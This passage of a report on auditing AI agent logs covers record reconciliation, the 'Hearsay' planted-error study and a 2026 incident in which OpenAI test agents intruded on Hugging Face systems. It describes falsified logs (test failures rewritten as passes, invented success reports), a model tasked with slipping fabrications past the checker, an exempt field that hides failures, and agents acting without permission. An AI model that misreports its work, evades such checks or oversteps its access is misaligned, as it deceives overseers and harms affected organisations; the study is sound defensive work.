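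In one evaluation, Du and Chen introduced faults while language models with different roles worked together on school mathematics problems. They then measured how far each method's assignment of responsibility was from the correct values. The gap was 0.159 for the version of Audita that does not see the problems' answers and 0.589 for a language model acting as judge. However, the correct values follow the same theory of responsibility as Audita, and nearly every failure had two responsible agents, so a judge that had to name one culprit could not do well.

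The other evaluation simulated factory incidents modelled on public reports of robot accidents. Audita's assignments of responsibility exactly matched the researchers' separate calculation. It blamed no one in 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, whereas the language-model judges always named a culprit. Forged messages did not change Audita's verdicts. When the researchers removed the signatures and seals from the record, the same forgeries got an innocent agent blamed in all 450 trials.

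These results show that the software applies its definitions correctly and benefits from signed records. Du and Chen tested no physical robots or production systems, so the results do not establish how it would perform in a real factory or company. On 184 existing agent logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of Audita named the responsible agent correctly 41 percent of the time, compared with 41 to 51 percent for the language-model judges. Much of Audita's advantage therefore depends on replaying events, which many users of hosted models cannot do exactly.

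### What linked logs cannot reach

Like receipts, linked logs miss actions that involve only one party, such as A deleting files from its own server. They can also contain false inputs. Haeberlen and colleagues mention a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. The station's program may run perfectly, and other nodes would need another station or a satellite image to discover the error. A's harness could likewise log a false stock level and then order exactly what that level requires.

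Linked logs also miss messages sent over another channel. A's staff could place order 7 by telephone, or its agent could use a second account with a key that the witnesses do not associate with A. Du and Chen measured the effect in their simulation by moving 31 percent of the agents' coordination off the recorded channel. Audita then missed 0.157 of the responsibility but did not wrongly blame anyone in 1,200 trials. In a real investigation nobody would know how much coordination had taken place off the channel, so an agent that Audita clears may still have been involved.

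If every party that saw an action hides it, the remaining records can still be consistent. Haeberlen and colleagues think this matters little in practice, because a fault that no correct node can observe has no effect on the correct nodes. That is reasonable for a file-sharing network, but an auditor checking A's 800-unit limit wants to know about order 7 even if neither A nor B objects to it, and a tax authority might too. They need a record from someone else the order affected, such as the haulier or the bank.

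## Comparing two records and interpreting the differences

An auditor who has obtained supplier B's record of the orders still has to match it against Firm A's log and find out why some entries do not match. Accountants call this reconciliation. The steps are:

1. Write down the claim, the period it covers and the rule for reaching a verdict.
2. Agree on an identifier that both parties store with each order, and on what counts as one order.
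3. Decide how far the two clocks may differ and how to treat repeated attempts.
4. Look up every entry of A's log in B's record, and every entry of B's record in A's log.
5. Put each result into one of four classes: the entries agree, only A has one, only B has one, or the two conflict.
6. Look for the cause of each difference, then apply the rule.

Zhao advises setting the rule before comparing the records, because A could otherwise look at the differences and propose an exception for each one that reflects badly on it.

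Honest researchers face a similar temptation. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment with 28 planted errors that Zhao cites. The researchers compare a harness's log with a ledger kept by a separate process, which records the harness's traffic with the model and the programs the harness starts. The comparison needs exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself, such as an error message it sends back to the model. Dai and colleagues define these exemptions by the record's structure, never its content, so nobody can excuse a particular sentence. For one test, however, they wrote part of the exemption list after reading the records, and they concede that the false-alarm rate for that test is not a clean measurement.

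An order can fall inside the audited period in one record and outside it in the other. If A sends an order at 23:59:58 on 31 March, it may reach B in April, so the auditor should also ask B for its records from the first hours of April.

### Identifiers, clocks and retries

Without a shared identifier, one omission can look like many errors. In the ten-order day, A's harness left out order 7 and numbered the rest without a gap. If the auditor pairs the two records by position, A's entry 7 (40 units) conflicts with B's order 7 (900 units), and entries 8 and 9 conflict as well. With the false figure for order 4, that makes four conflicts and one unmatched order. Matching by an identifier sent with each order correctly yields one conflict and one order that only B has.

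Agreeing on an identifier can be difficult. EU rules require both sides of a securities financing deal, such as a loan of shares, to report it under the same identifier. At the end of 2024, 35 percent of these identifiers were unpaired, according to S&P Global (2025). That figure does not distinguish deals that only one side reported from deals that both sides reported under different identifiers. The *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, lists timestamps, quantities and transaction codes as the main inconsistencies in another set of EU trade reports.

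The parties also have to count the same way. An order for three products may be one entry at A and three at B. Dai and colleagues divide every log into units. Each unit is one piece of the agent's text, the details of one tool call, or the output of one tool. They needed a separate rule of 15 to 26 lines for each log format.

The auditor can estimate the difference between the clocks from the orders that match. If B's times are nearly always about 40 seconds later than A's, a gap of 43 seconds is ordinary, but one of two hours needs an explanation. Matching by identifier and using the times as a check is safer than matching by time. If identifiers are missing and the auditor matches by time and quantity, allowing for a large time difference may lead them to mistake two separate orders for 60 units for the same order.

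Retries cause a different mismatch. If A's harness gets no answer, it may send an order three times, leaving three entries in A's log and one in B's. Counting attempts that share an identifier as one order removes the difference. But if the harness gave each attempt a new identifier, B may have shipped the goods three times, and the auditor should count the three orders separately.

Each entry may match only once. Otherwise, A could enter a genuine order twice and both copies would match the same entry in B's record. Dai and colleagues gave an AI model their rules and asked it to add false text to logs without triggering the check. It succeeded by copying sentences already in the log, because the check tested only whether the outside ledger contained the sentence. A stricter version, in which each ledger entry can match only one log entry, prevented this after a small repair.

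### What each result can mean

| Result | Innocent explanations | Dishonest explanations | Evidence that helps to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entries agree | Both are right, or both copied the same wrong figure | A and B agreed on a false entry | A record from someone else, such as the haulier |
| Only A has an entry | The order got lost, B's software failed, or the identifiers differ | A invented the order, or B deleted it | B's signed receipt, or a gap in B's numbering |
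| Only B has an entry | A's harness crashed, or a person used the agent's account | A left the order out, or B invented it to send a bill | The order with A's signature, or a record of which program sent it |
| The entries conflict | One side counts cases and the other single items, or only one side logged a later change | Either side falsified the figure | The signed order, B's receipt and the delivery note |

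A signature is useful as evidence only against the party that made it. If an order appears only in A's log, A's own signature on it proves little, because A could sign an invented order at any time.

An entry that appears only in the outside record may be a request that was never carried out. Dai and colleagues found an example in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming agents, which accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sends three at once, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. The log therefore lacks three requests that the model made, but the harness carried out none of them. An auditor should count them as omissions when checking whether the log contains everything the model asked for, but not when checking whether it contains everything the agent did.

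The auditor then applies the rule from step 1. If A's signature on order 7 is genuine, that order contradicts the claim that A's agent stayed within 800 units. If B has the order but no signature, and nobody can tell who sent it, the auditor still cannot determine whether the claim is true.

### Which record to start from

By checking each of the nine entries in A's log against B's record, the auditor finds the false figure of 400 units and would also find any order that A had invented. This check misses order 7 because A's log does not contain it. The auditor can find that omission only by checking each entry in B's record against A's log.

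Financial auditors treat it as a basic rule that they cannot detect omitted items by sampling recorded ones. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, explains this and says that the auditor must select from a source that includes the omitted items. For example, the auditor can start from shipping documents to find unrecorded sales, or from later payments to find unrecorded purchases.

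A McGraw Hill auditing textbook describes almost exactly the case of A and B. To test whether a buyer has recorded all it owes, the auditor can reconcile suppliers' monthly statements with the buyer's accounts. The textbook also suggests asking suppliers to confirm their accounts, including those with small or zero balances. Those accounts matter because a buyer that leaves out a supplier's bills will appear to owe that supplier little or nothing.

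Some auditors still choose their samples of sales from ledger reports. The *Audit Monitoring Review* from ACCA, a professional body for accountants, lists this among the common deficiencies its reviewers find. The reviewers suggest sampling from sales orders or till rolls instead.

The wording of a request can introduce the same mistake. If the auditor sends B the nine entries and asks whether they are correct, B may check those nine and never mention a tenth. PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), on confirmations from outside parties, says that a blank form, which asks the other party to fill in the figure, may give more reliable evidence. Fewer parties may reply, since a blank form takes more work to complete. The auditor should also send the request and receive the answer directly, so that A has less opportunity to alter either.

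### How many entries to check

In an invented example, A logs 970 orders over a month and B logs 980. The two logs match on 960 orders, leaving 10 only in A's log and 20 only in B's.

A computer can match all of them in moments, and then there is no reason to sample. Sampling is useful when each check takes a person's time, for instance because somebody has to find a paper delivery note. Suppose the auditor picks 100 of B's 980 entries at random and looks for each in A's log. The first of the 20 missing orders escapes the sample with probability 880/980. If it does, the next escapes with probability 879/979, and so on. The chance that all 20 escape is

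880/980 × 879/979 × … × 861/961 ≈ 0.11

so the auditor has about an 89 percent chance of meeting at least one. If A had left out only one order, the chance would be 100/980, or about 10 percent.

| Orders missing from A's log | Chance that a sample of 100 includes at least one | Sample needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 89 percent | About 135 |
| 1 | 10 percent | 931 |

Random sampling is therefore likely to find a frequent fault but can easily miss a single omission. It is suitable for testing a claim that A's log is nearly complete. A single order can break the 800-unit limit, so to check that limit the auditor should look up every order above 800 units in B's record. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors individually examine any items for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling.

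The parties must not be able to predict the sample. In *Verifiable Network-Performance Measurements*, Argyraki, Maniatis and Singla (2010) studied how internet providers could report honestly on the data they lose or delay. They reject simple sampling because a provider that knows which packets will be sampled can send those ahead of the rest, and neighbouring providers have a reason to help it. An auditor of A should pick the sample after A has committed to its log with a checkpoint.

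The auditor should sample one record and search the whole of the other, rather than sample both. If the auditor draws a tenth of A's log and a tenth of B's record, a matching pair has only a one in a hundred chance of appearing in both samples. On average, fewer than ten of the 960 pairs would appear, and most sampled entries would seem to have no partner. When two complete lists are too large or too private to match, statisticians can still correct for this effect. *On the Problem of Matching Lists by Samples* (1959) considers how to estimate the number of names that two lists share, for example when a government wants to know how many people received cheques from several of its offices.

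The kind of order missing matters as much as the number. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, auditors should consider whether misstatements come from error or fraud. If the 20 orders missing from A's log vary in size like the rest, a crash or software fault is the more likely cause. If all 20 exceed 800 units, A may have programmed its harness to leave them out. But a harness that fails on four-digit quantities could produce a similar pattern, so the auditor should examine the code before accusing anyone.

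### Estimating what both logs missed

The comparison found 990 distinct orders. There may be others that neither party logged, and under one strong assumption the auditor can estimate how many.

Of the 980 orders in B's record, A logged 960, or about 98 percent. If A's harness logs orders at the same rate whether or not B logs them, A's 970 entries are also about 98 percent of all orders. The total is then

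970 × 980 / 960 ≈ 990.2

which is 0.2 more than the 990 that the auditor has already found. The same answer comes directly from the unmatched entries, as 10 × 20 / 960 ≈ 0.2. So if the two parties miss orders independently, probably none escaped both.

Biologists call this the Lincoln–Petersen method and use it to count animals. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of the next catch has marks. *On a Method of Estimating Birth and Death Rates* (Sekar and Deming, 1949) applied the idea to births and deaths, using a second list to estimate how many events the official register had missed.

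Now suppose A and B also agreed to hide 50 orders, and neither logged them. A still has 970 entries, B has 980, and 960 match. The formula uses only these three counts, so the estimate of missing orders is still 0.2, although at least 50 are missing. The formula assumes that the parties' omissions are unrelated, but A and B agreed to omit the same 50 orders.

Accidental faults can also break the assumption. If A and B use the same messaging software and it drops very long orders before either log records them, both logs will lack the same orders and the estimate will again be too low. Matching errors can make the estimate too high. If a fault garbles the identifiers of 100 genuine pairs, the auditor will count 860 matches, 110 orders only in A's log and 120 only in B's. The formula then gives about 15 orders missing from both logs, when there may be none. False entries also distort the result,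 because the formula treats an order that A invented as one that B failed to record.

Demographers had the same difficulties. *The Determination of Vital Rates in the Absence of Registration Data* describes the problems of confirming that two records concern the same event and keeping two recording systems independent. It also says that record quality may decline as a project goes on.

A high estimate suggests that both logs are unreliable, but a low one does little to show that they are reliable if A and B had a reason to cooperate. In that case, the auditor should search the haulier's delivery notes for deliveries that match no order in either log.

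### Comparing records without disclosing them

A and B may not want to show each other, or even an auditor, every order they have handled. They can exchange hashes of the entries and reveal only the entries whose hashes don't match. The first kind of receipt that Argyraki and colleagues consider is similar, since it contains a fingerprint of a packet and the time, but not the packet.

Hashes match only if both sides enter exactly the same characters. "4000" and "4,000" give different hashes, and so does the same moment written in two time zones. A and B must therefore agree on a format and leave out anything that legitimately differs, such as each party's own timestamp. As with hashes in a public log, they also need a random value in each order to stop anyone from guessing the quantity. A can send this value with the order.

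If A and B record different quantities for order 4 and hash whole orders, one hash will appear only in A's record and another only in B's. These hashes will look like an invented order and an omitted one. Hashing the identifier separately from the details lets A and B pair the entries before comparing the details.

A and B then know that the details differ, but not which detail, by how much, or who is wrong. A rounding difference of one unit looks the same as 400 in place of 4,000. Hashing each field separately would show that the difference is in the quantity. To find out how large it is and who is wrong, A and B have to reveal the figures and produce the signed order.

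Exchanging hashes also lets each party keep the other's list and, if it learns or guesses the random values, test guesses about its entries later. Private set intersection, a family of cryptographic methods, avoids this. Each party learns which of its entries the other also has and how long the other's list is, but little else.

In one version, each party raises numbers to a secret power. Suppose A and B both convert the same order into the number 3. A's secret power is 5 and B's is 7, and after each calculation they keep only the remainder from dividing by 23.

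1. A raises 3 to the power 5, gets 13, and sends it to B.
2. B raises 13 to the power 7 and gets 9.
3. B also raises its own 3 to the power 7, gets 2, and sends it to A.
4. A raises 2 to the power 5 and gets 9 as well.

The results are equal because it doesn't matter which of the two powers is applied first. Two orders that start as different numbers would end as different numbers. With numbers hundreds of digits long, neither party can work back from what it receives to the other's orders.

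The method compares the entries each party submits, which may differ from those in its log. If A suspects that B will submit order 7, A can submit it too, even though A's log omits it, and the comparison will show no difference. An auditor who has A's log can prevent this by checking that A's submissions come from the log its checkpoint commits to. If only A receives the result, A may learn about a difference and not report it.

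### Records from three or more services

When A and B disagree and neither has a useful signature, a third record may help. Suppose B passes each order to a factory, C, which hires a haulier, D. For order 4, A's log lists 400 units, while the records of B, C and D all list 4,000.

The matching records of B, C and D should count as one account against A's, because C knows only what B told it and D knows only what C told it. If B changed 400 to 4,000 before passing the order on, C and D would honestly record the same false figure. Their records do show that the figure didn't change after B passed it on, so A and B are the parties to question.

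A vote is better evidence if each party can check the original message. *Lacan* (2026) describes a design for tracing abuse in anonymous networks, in which messages pass through a series of relays. The sender attaches a separate authentication code for every relay, so each can verify the encrypted message without relying on the relay before it. When somebody reports a message, a verifier asks all the relays on its path whether they carried it and accepts the majority's answer. This works only if most of the relays are honest. A could get a similar benefit by requiring B to pass A's signed order along the chain, so that C and D can read the quantity in it.

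Suppose B says that it passed order 7 to C, and C says that the order never came. Barak, Goldberg and Xiao (2009), in *Protocols and Lower Bounds for Failure Localization in the Internet*, explain why a sender can trace such a failure only to the link between two neighbours. C may be ignoring B's messages, or B may be withholding them and pretending that C is silent, and the two cases look the same from outside. The link itself may also have failed, and a dishonest party can imitate an ordinary fault.

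C is in a better position than the auditor. As Argyraki and colleagues point out, if the link works and C knows that nothing arrived, it knows that B is lying and can stop dealing with B. C could cover for B by saying that it received the order, but it would then have to admit losing the order or claim to have passed it to D, who would deny it. Any party that supports the lie must either accept the blame or accuse the next party.

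That pressure disappears if the auditor collects records from A, B and C but not from D, because C can then say that it received the order and passed it on, and nobody will contradict it. The auditor should therefore follow the order to the end of the chain to find out whether anyone there received 900 units.

All the services also have to cooperate. Barak and colleagues prove that any secure method for locating such failures requires every intermediate party to hold secret keys. They doubt that competing internet companies would do this, and B's suppliers may be just as reluctant. A could make signed records a condition of its contract with B and require B to do the same with C and D.

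## Testing the comparison with planted errors

Researchers need logs with known errors to measure how well a comparison works. Dai and colleagues planted such errors for *Hearsay*, the source of the 28 false logs mentioned earlier, and extended the study in November 2026.

### Five harnesses, fourteen tasks, three kinds of error

The researchers ran five open-source harnesses for programming agents: aider, cline, mini-SWE-agent, opencode and SWE-agent. In each run, the agent had up to seven minutes to fix a fault in a program. Eight of the fourteen tasks recreate failures from production systems in small new programs. The other six come from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of faults in public software projects.

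Each harness attempted each task twice with each model, for a total of 140 runs per model. The agents used Claude Sonnet 5 first, then DeepSeek V4 Pro, and then GPT-5.5, which ran on three of the harnesses (84 runs) and later on the other two (56 runs).

A script planted three kinds of error in copies of the finished logs. An omission removes a message, a rewrite changes one (for example, from "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a test result), and a fabrication adds one that never occurred. These altered copies stand in for logs that were already false when the harness wrote them. In a smaller test, a modified version of aider wrote a false log during the run.

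### Logs that an outsider cannot check

Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. None kept a tamper-evident log that an outsider could check against something the framework had not written. Three kept a separate append-only audit log, but a reader has to trust the framework that wrote it. The other thirteen had no such log, kept session files only so that work could resume, or rewrote their own history in normal use.

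AI models did this scoring, and models from two vendors agreed that no framework qualified. People rechecked some of the study's other scores but none of these. Claude Code is not among the sixteen because its source code is not public.

In 14 runs, the modified aider left the model's first reply out of its log. In another 14, it added a paragraph that the model never wrote, reporting that the agent had re-run all the tests and that they had passed. The hash chain over the log still verified in all 28 runs, so it detected neither change.

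Unmodified harnesses lose entries too. In the 28 runs of SWE-agent with GPT-5.5, the model requested 412 tool calls, and 37 are missing from the logs. At least one is missing in 19 of the runs. The one-call limit described earlier caused 21 of these omissions. Another 14 of the missing calls contained a timeout setting that SWE-agent also rejects without logging, and two remain unexplained. Across 365 unaltered logs from all three models, the researchers count 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent.

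### How well readers spot a false log

Dai and colleagues tested whether an auditor could recognise a false log by reading it carefully, using 115 pairs of logs from the first 140 runs. Each pair had an original and an altered copy, and readers judged one log at a time. Three AI models read every log. Twenty volunteers shared the work so that three people judged each log, and the majority of those three decided the verdict.

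| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Logs with an omission flagged | Clean logs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49 percent | 39 percent | 5 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85 percent | 83 percent | 42 percent |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 percent | 22 percent | 20 percent |
| People, by majority | 37 percent | 35 percent | 10 percent |

Gemini caught 85 percent of the false logs but also flagged many honest ones. Suppose 100 of an auditor's 1,000 logs are false. At these rates, Gemini would flag 85 of the false logs and 375 honest ones. Claude would flag 49 false logs and 47 honest ones, so it would miss about half the false logs, and about half its alarms would be wrong. DeepSeek flagged logs with an omission hardly more often than clean ones.

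The researchers made the alterations hard to see by repairing their script until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both copies side by side, could pick the altered one only 57.5 percent of the time. Cruder alterations would be easier to catch, and a stronger model might find more fabrications. But some omissions leave a log that an honest run could have produced, as in Zhao's proof of Corollary 3, and no reader can detect those from the log alone.

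The results also depended on the question asked. When the researchers asked Claude what had happened in the 14 runs with the added paragraph, it quoted the paragraph every time as the agent's own report. When they asked whether the log was a faithful account, it objected to the paragraph every time because the log contained no output from the tests. The direct question did little to reveal omissions, since Claude called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest logs.

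In a different task, the same models correctly named the programming fault in 74 to 91 percent of the first 140 runs, using the harness's log, the failing test's output and the final code changes. They were much worse at judging their evidence. They described 87 to 96 percent of their citations as corroborated by something other than the agent's own words, but only 41 to 69 percent were corroborated under the researchers' rules. An auditor should therefore check what supports each citation, even when a model's report is correct and confident.

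### A second record at two boundaries

Every harness has to call a model and act on a computer, and Dai and colleagues recorded both. A proxy, a program that relays all traffic between harness and model, copies each request and reply. Another program records each process that starts, each file that changes and each exit code, the number a program returns to report success or failure when it ends. Both kinds of record go into a hash-chained ledger outside the harness, and a public service timestamps the latest entry.

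The proxy added about 1.2 milliseconds to a model call. The ledger took 2.8 times as much space as the logs it checked, mainly because two harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the researchers saved every version. Storing only the necessary content would take about 1.1 times as much space as the logs.

The researchers then matched the ledger and the log in both directions. They found all 14 missing replies and all 14 added paragraphs in the 28 runs of the modified aider. The same checks flagged nothing in 28 logs from the unmodified harness. They also caught 98 of the 115 altered logs that the readers had judged, but here the researchers could compare against the clean copy, which an auditor would not have. Most of the misses were in logs from SWE-agent, which the researchers checked in only one direction.

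Both checks compare the log with the model traffic, but neither confirms that every process that started has a log entry. At Firm A, they would catch a harness that logged 400 units after the model had asked for 4,000, but they would miss one that ran an ordering program without a request from the model and neither logged the run nor reported it to the model. The ledger would contain that process, but someone would have to look for it.

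Giving the AI readers the ledger changed how often they named the fault by at most about two percentage points in the first 140 runs, so it was no substitute for matching. The researchers did not test whether readers with the ledger could spot altered logs.

### Rules fixed before and after reading

An auditor receives one log, has no clean copy to compare it with, and should use rules fixed in advance. The table gives the results of the tests that came closest to these conditions.

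| Runs | Omissions found | Rewrites found | Fabrications found | All alterations found | Clean logs flagged in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand, 1 of 115 with later ones added |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, the other two harnesses | 21 of 21 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 23 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

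The first row is the test with the late exemptions mentioned earlier, so the drop from 37 false alarms to 1 is not a fair measure. Most of the 37 had the same harmless cause. When a run ends, the harness logs the last tool output but does not send it to the model, so the ledger of model traffic has no matching entry. The researchers had exempted such outputs for one harness and later exempted them for two more.

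For the next 84 runs, they committed all rules and exemptions before the first run started. The check for added or changed text flagged no clean logs. The check for missing text flagged 15 clean logs, all from SWE-agent, and those logs did lack tool calls that the model had requested. An auditor using these checks would therefore still have alarms to investigate, but they would not be false alarms.

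To test whether the rules were too loose to flag anything, the researchers compared 199 clean logs with the ledger of a run on a different task, and the check flagged every one. The absence of false alarms in the 84 clean logs is still a small-sample result. If the true false-alarm rate were 3.5 percent, a sample that size would produce none about one time in twenty.

The exemptions also allow some false entries to go undetected. Of the 66 alterations, two were missed, and one of those changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a run's last tool output, which the rules exempt. An operator who wants to hide a failed final test would alter that output.

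The last row also needs a caveat, because the researchers' preregistered scoring script could not read opencode's exported database properly and found only 3 of its 8 omissions. After they decoded the export, the same check found all 8. With the original script, the total would be 47 of 56.

In the test mentioned earlier, the model that knew the rules wrote 100 fabrications over two rounds of 50. The original checks caught 65. The stricter version, which the researchers completed between the rounds, caught all 50 in the second round. It also flagged 2 of 21 clean cline logs, while the original checks flagged none.

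### When the harness tells the model the same lie

The comparison with model traffic fails if the harness also gives the model false information. Suppose Firm A's harness sends an order for 4,000 units, reports an order for 400 to the model, and logs 400. The log and the record of model traffic then both show 400.

Dai and colleagues built a case like this with mini-SWE-agent. They added code that changed the result of a task's main test to a pass whenever it failed, before the model or the log received it. This happened in 11 of 14 runs. Each time, the model traffic contained the false result, but the environment record held the test program's real exit code. Comparing the exit code with the log detected the false result in all 11 runs and produced no false alarms in 14 runs with no falsified results.

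In most of these runs the agent fixed the program anyway, and the fault remained in only two. For those two, Claude Sonnet 5 said the fault was still there when it had only the log, but said the agent had fixed it when it also had the ledger. A second record containing the same lie can make a reader more likely to believe it.

An exit code shows little more than whether a program succeeded. If the program succeeds and the harness changes a number in its output, the exit code stays the same. For a purchase, the better counterpart to the environment record is supplier B's own record, which contains the quantity that arrived.

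### Who can vouch for the ledger

The results depend on the harness being unable to bypass the proxy or edit the ledger. The researchers enforced both restrictions in the 84 runs with GPT-5.5. The harness had no network connection except through the proxy, and no attempt to connect elsewhere succeeded. The programs that recorded the harness's log and the model traffic used separate database accounts, so neither could write entries in the other's name.

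The operator owns the database and can still rewrite it. The model provider holds copies of the model calls that the operator cannot change, so Dai and colleagues retrieved them for all 708 calls in these runs. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and the checks gave the same findings with either source.

In the later runs of cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only 426 of the 584 calls. All 426 matched, but the other 158 calls had no outside witness. Unlike the other three harnesses, these two receive the model's replies piece by piece as the model writes them. Operators who rely on the provider as a witness should therefore test in advance whether they can retrieve a copy of every call.

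An auditor also needs to know which copies to ask for. The researchers had a full list of identifiers and used it to retrieve each copy. If Firm A supplied the list, it could leave out the identifier of an embarrassing call. The auditor should get the list from the provider, or at least the total number of calls for the period.

### From coding runs to business records

The study's task was easier than an auditor's, partly because the runs were short and all were programming work. A harness that works for hours has to summarise earlier conversation to make room for new messages, and these summaries may be missing from the log too. Even though the study's runs were short, aider's log lacked a summary in two of those with DeepSeek.

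The researchers were also the only operator, and they kept the ledger honestly. Their results show that an honest record-keeper can expose a dishonest harness, which is useful to a firm that worries about its own software or a vendor's. An outsider who distrusts the firm needs the provider's copies or another record the firm does not control. The study tested this with one provider.

No two independent companies took part, and a comparison of A's and B's records will probably produce more false alarms than the study found. The ledger and the harness's log normally contain identical text, so a simple match works. A and B record an order in different formats, by different clocks, and may count retries differently. The results don't show how many more false alarms to expect.

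The high detection rates also come from alterations chosen by a script. A dishonest operator would pick the entries that matter most and hide them in places the rules do not cover. The test with the informed model partly addresses this, but that model could only add false text, so the test did not cover omissions.

### How other tests differ

Most other recent work tests a different account or relies on a different record. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) tests what a model tells its user. The software that runs the tools signs a receipt for each call with a key the model does not have, then compares the model's answer with the receipts. If an email search returned three messages and the model reports five, the answer conflicts with the receipt.

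Basu tested the comparison on 1,200 answers with planted errors and 600 clean ones, in four languages. The comparison caught 91 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the clean answers. The 91 percent looks slightly high, because the errors were of six equally common types and the detection rates for those types average 87 percent. All the cases are synthetic. More importantly, the receipts come from the harness, so if Firm A's harness made no receipt for order 7, this method would have nothing to compare.

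Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 real sessions of programming agents without planting any errors. They compared each agent's final summary with the harness's log of its tool calls, which they assumed was true. The summaries mentioned only about one in eleven actions. Summaries are supposed to be short, so these omissions don't indicate dishonesty, but a manager who reads only the summary has no record of most of the work.

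Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked a model whether the log supported individual claims in the summaries, and checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human reader found unsupported, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts. This fits the *Hearsay* result that models overrate the evidence in a log.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes the design closest to *Hearsay*. The agent writes its own record, while three separate programs log its messages to tools, its shell commands and its file changes. A script matches the agent's record with these logs in both directions and gives a score between 0 and 1. It should catch an agent that reports a search in the Montreal region when its request named Ashburn. Because the script looks for a matching entry for every command, it could also find a command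 that the model never requested, which the *Hearsay* checks cannot. But Vispute and Kadam had only planned their evaluation, so there are no detection rates to compare.

| Design | Account under test | Record treated as true | What could escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | The harness's log | Model traffic, and exit codes in one test | Commands the harness runs without telling the model |
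| Basu | The model's answer | Receipts from the software that runs the tools | Calls for which that software makes no receipt |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | The agent's final summary | The harness's log | Anything the harness did not log |
| Vispute and Kadam | The agent's own record | Logs of tool messages, commands and file changes | Network requests from inside a program that is already running |

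Two other projects deliberately damage records but do not compare them with a second record. *NovaFabric* (2026) tests whether a cryptographic seal reveals three kinds of change to a finished record. This tests only integrity, so a harness that falsified the record during the run would pass. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) degrades records in eight ways to test whether they still contain enough evidence to reconstruct a decision. Dai and colleagues point out that DEMM-Bench's records are synthetic and share one standard format, whereas theirs come from real harnesses, each with its own format.

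When the logs are gone, some information may survive in the text the agents wrote. *Auditable Agents* reports tests of a method that gives each agent's text a faint statistical pattern, which an auditor with the right key can recognise. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 percent of the text to the right agent. In a harder test with every agent identifier removed, its score for identifying agents was 22 to 24 percent, against 0 to 4 percent for other methods. The pattern could help an investigator work out which agent drafted an order, but it would not show whether anyone sent it.

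## What outside records showed in the 2026 AI agent incidents

Dai and colleagues could calculate detection rates because they had planted the errors themselves and knew how many there were. Nobody has such a count for the 2026 incidents, in which AI agents acted without permission on the systems of companies and public bodies. The published accounts do show who held records of the agents' actions, who noticed first, and what the parties learned by combining their records.

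The best documented case is the July intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which was testing their cybersecurity skills with ExploitGym.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9–13 July | The agents take the actions that Hugging Face later recovers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible |
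| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about its own agents, which staff do not connect with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare findings, and OpenAI links the attack to its agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the link |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline |
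| 26 August | OpenAI and a team of outside investigators publish separate reports |

### How two companies found that they had the same incident

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which its monitoring software flagged in the week of 13 July. The software uses language models to sort security signals. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack by an autonomous agent system, reconstructed from more than 17,000 recorded events. The company could tell what the agents had done to its systems, but not which model the agents used.

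Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI held transcripts of those agents but did not know what the agents were doing. It had received earlier warnings about agents in the same test. According to OpenAI's report, an alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that the run did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took an internal service offline, then resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

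The link between OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face came from a request for help. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials (keys that give access to accounts or systems) among files the agents had stored with another company. They contacted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account in its own investigation.

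The credentials alone made a link possible but did not prove it, since two intruders could have obtained the same ones. The server name was stronger evidence because it pointed to OpenAI. These details happened to serve as a shared identifier. If the agents had left fewer traces in common, the companies might have kept investigating two separate incidents. On 17 July they had already been in contact about the attack without realising that OpenAI's agents were behind it.

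OpenAI might have found the intrusion without Hugging Face's disclosure, because its own investigation had led it to the credentials. But that happened a week after the last action Hugging Face recovered, and Hugging Face's reply turned a suspicion into a probable match within a day.

### Logs from a third party's sandbox

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the summary of Hugging Face's technical timeline. The company recovered about 17,600 actions, which took place between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters.

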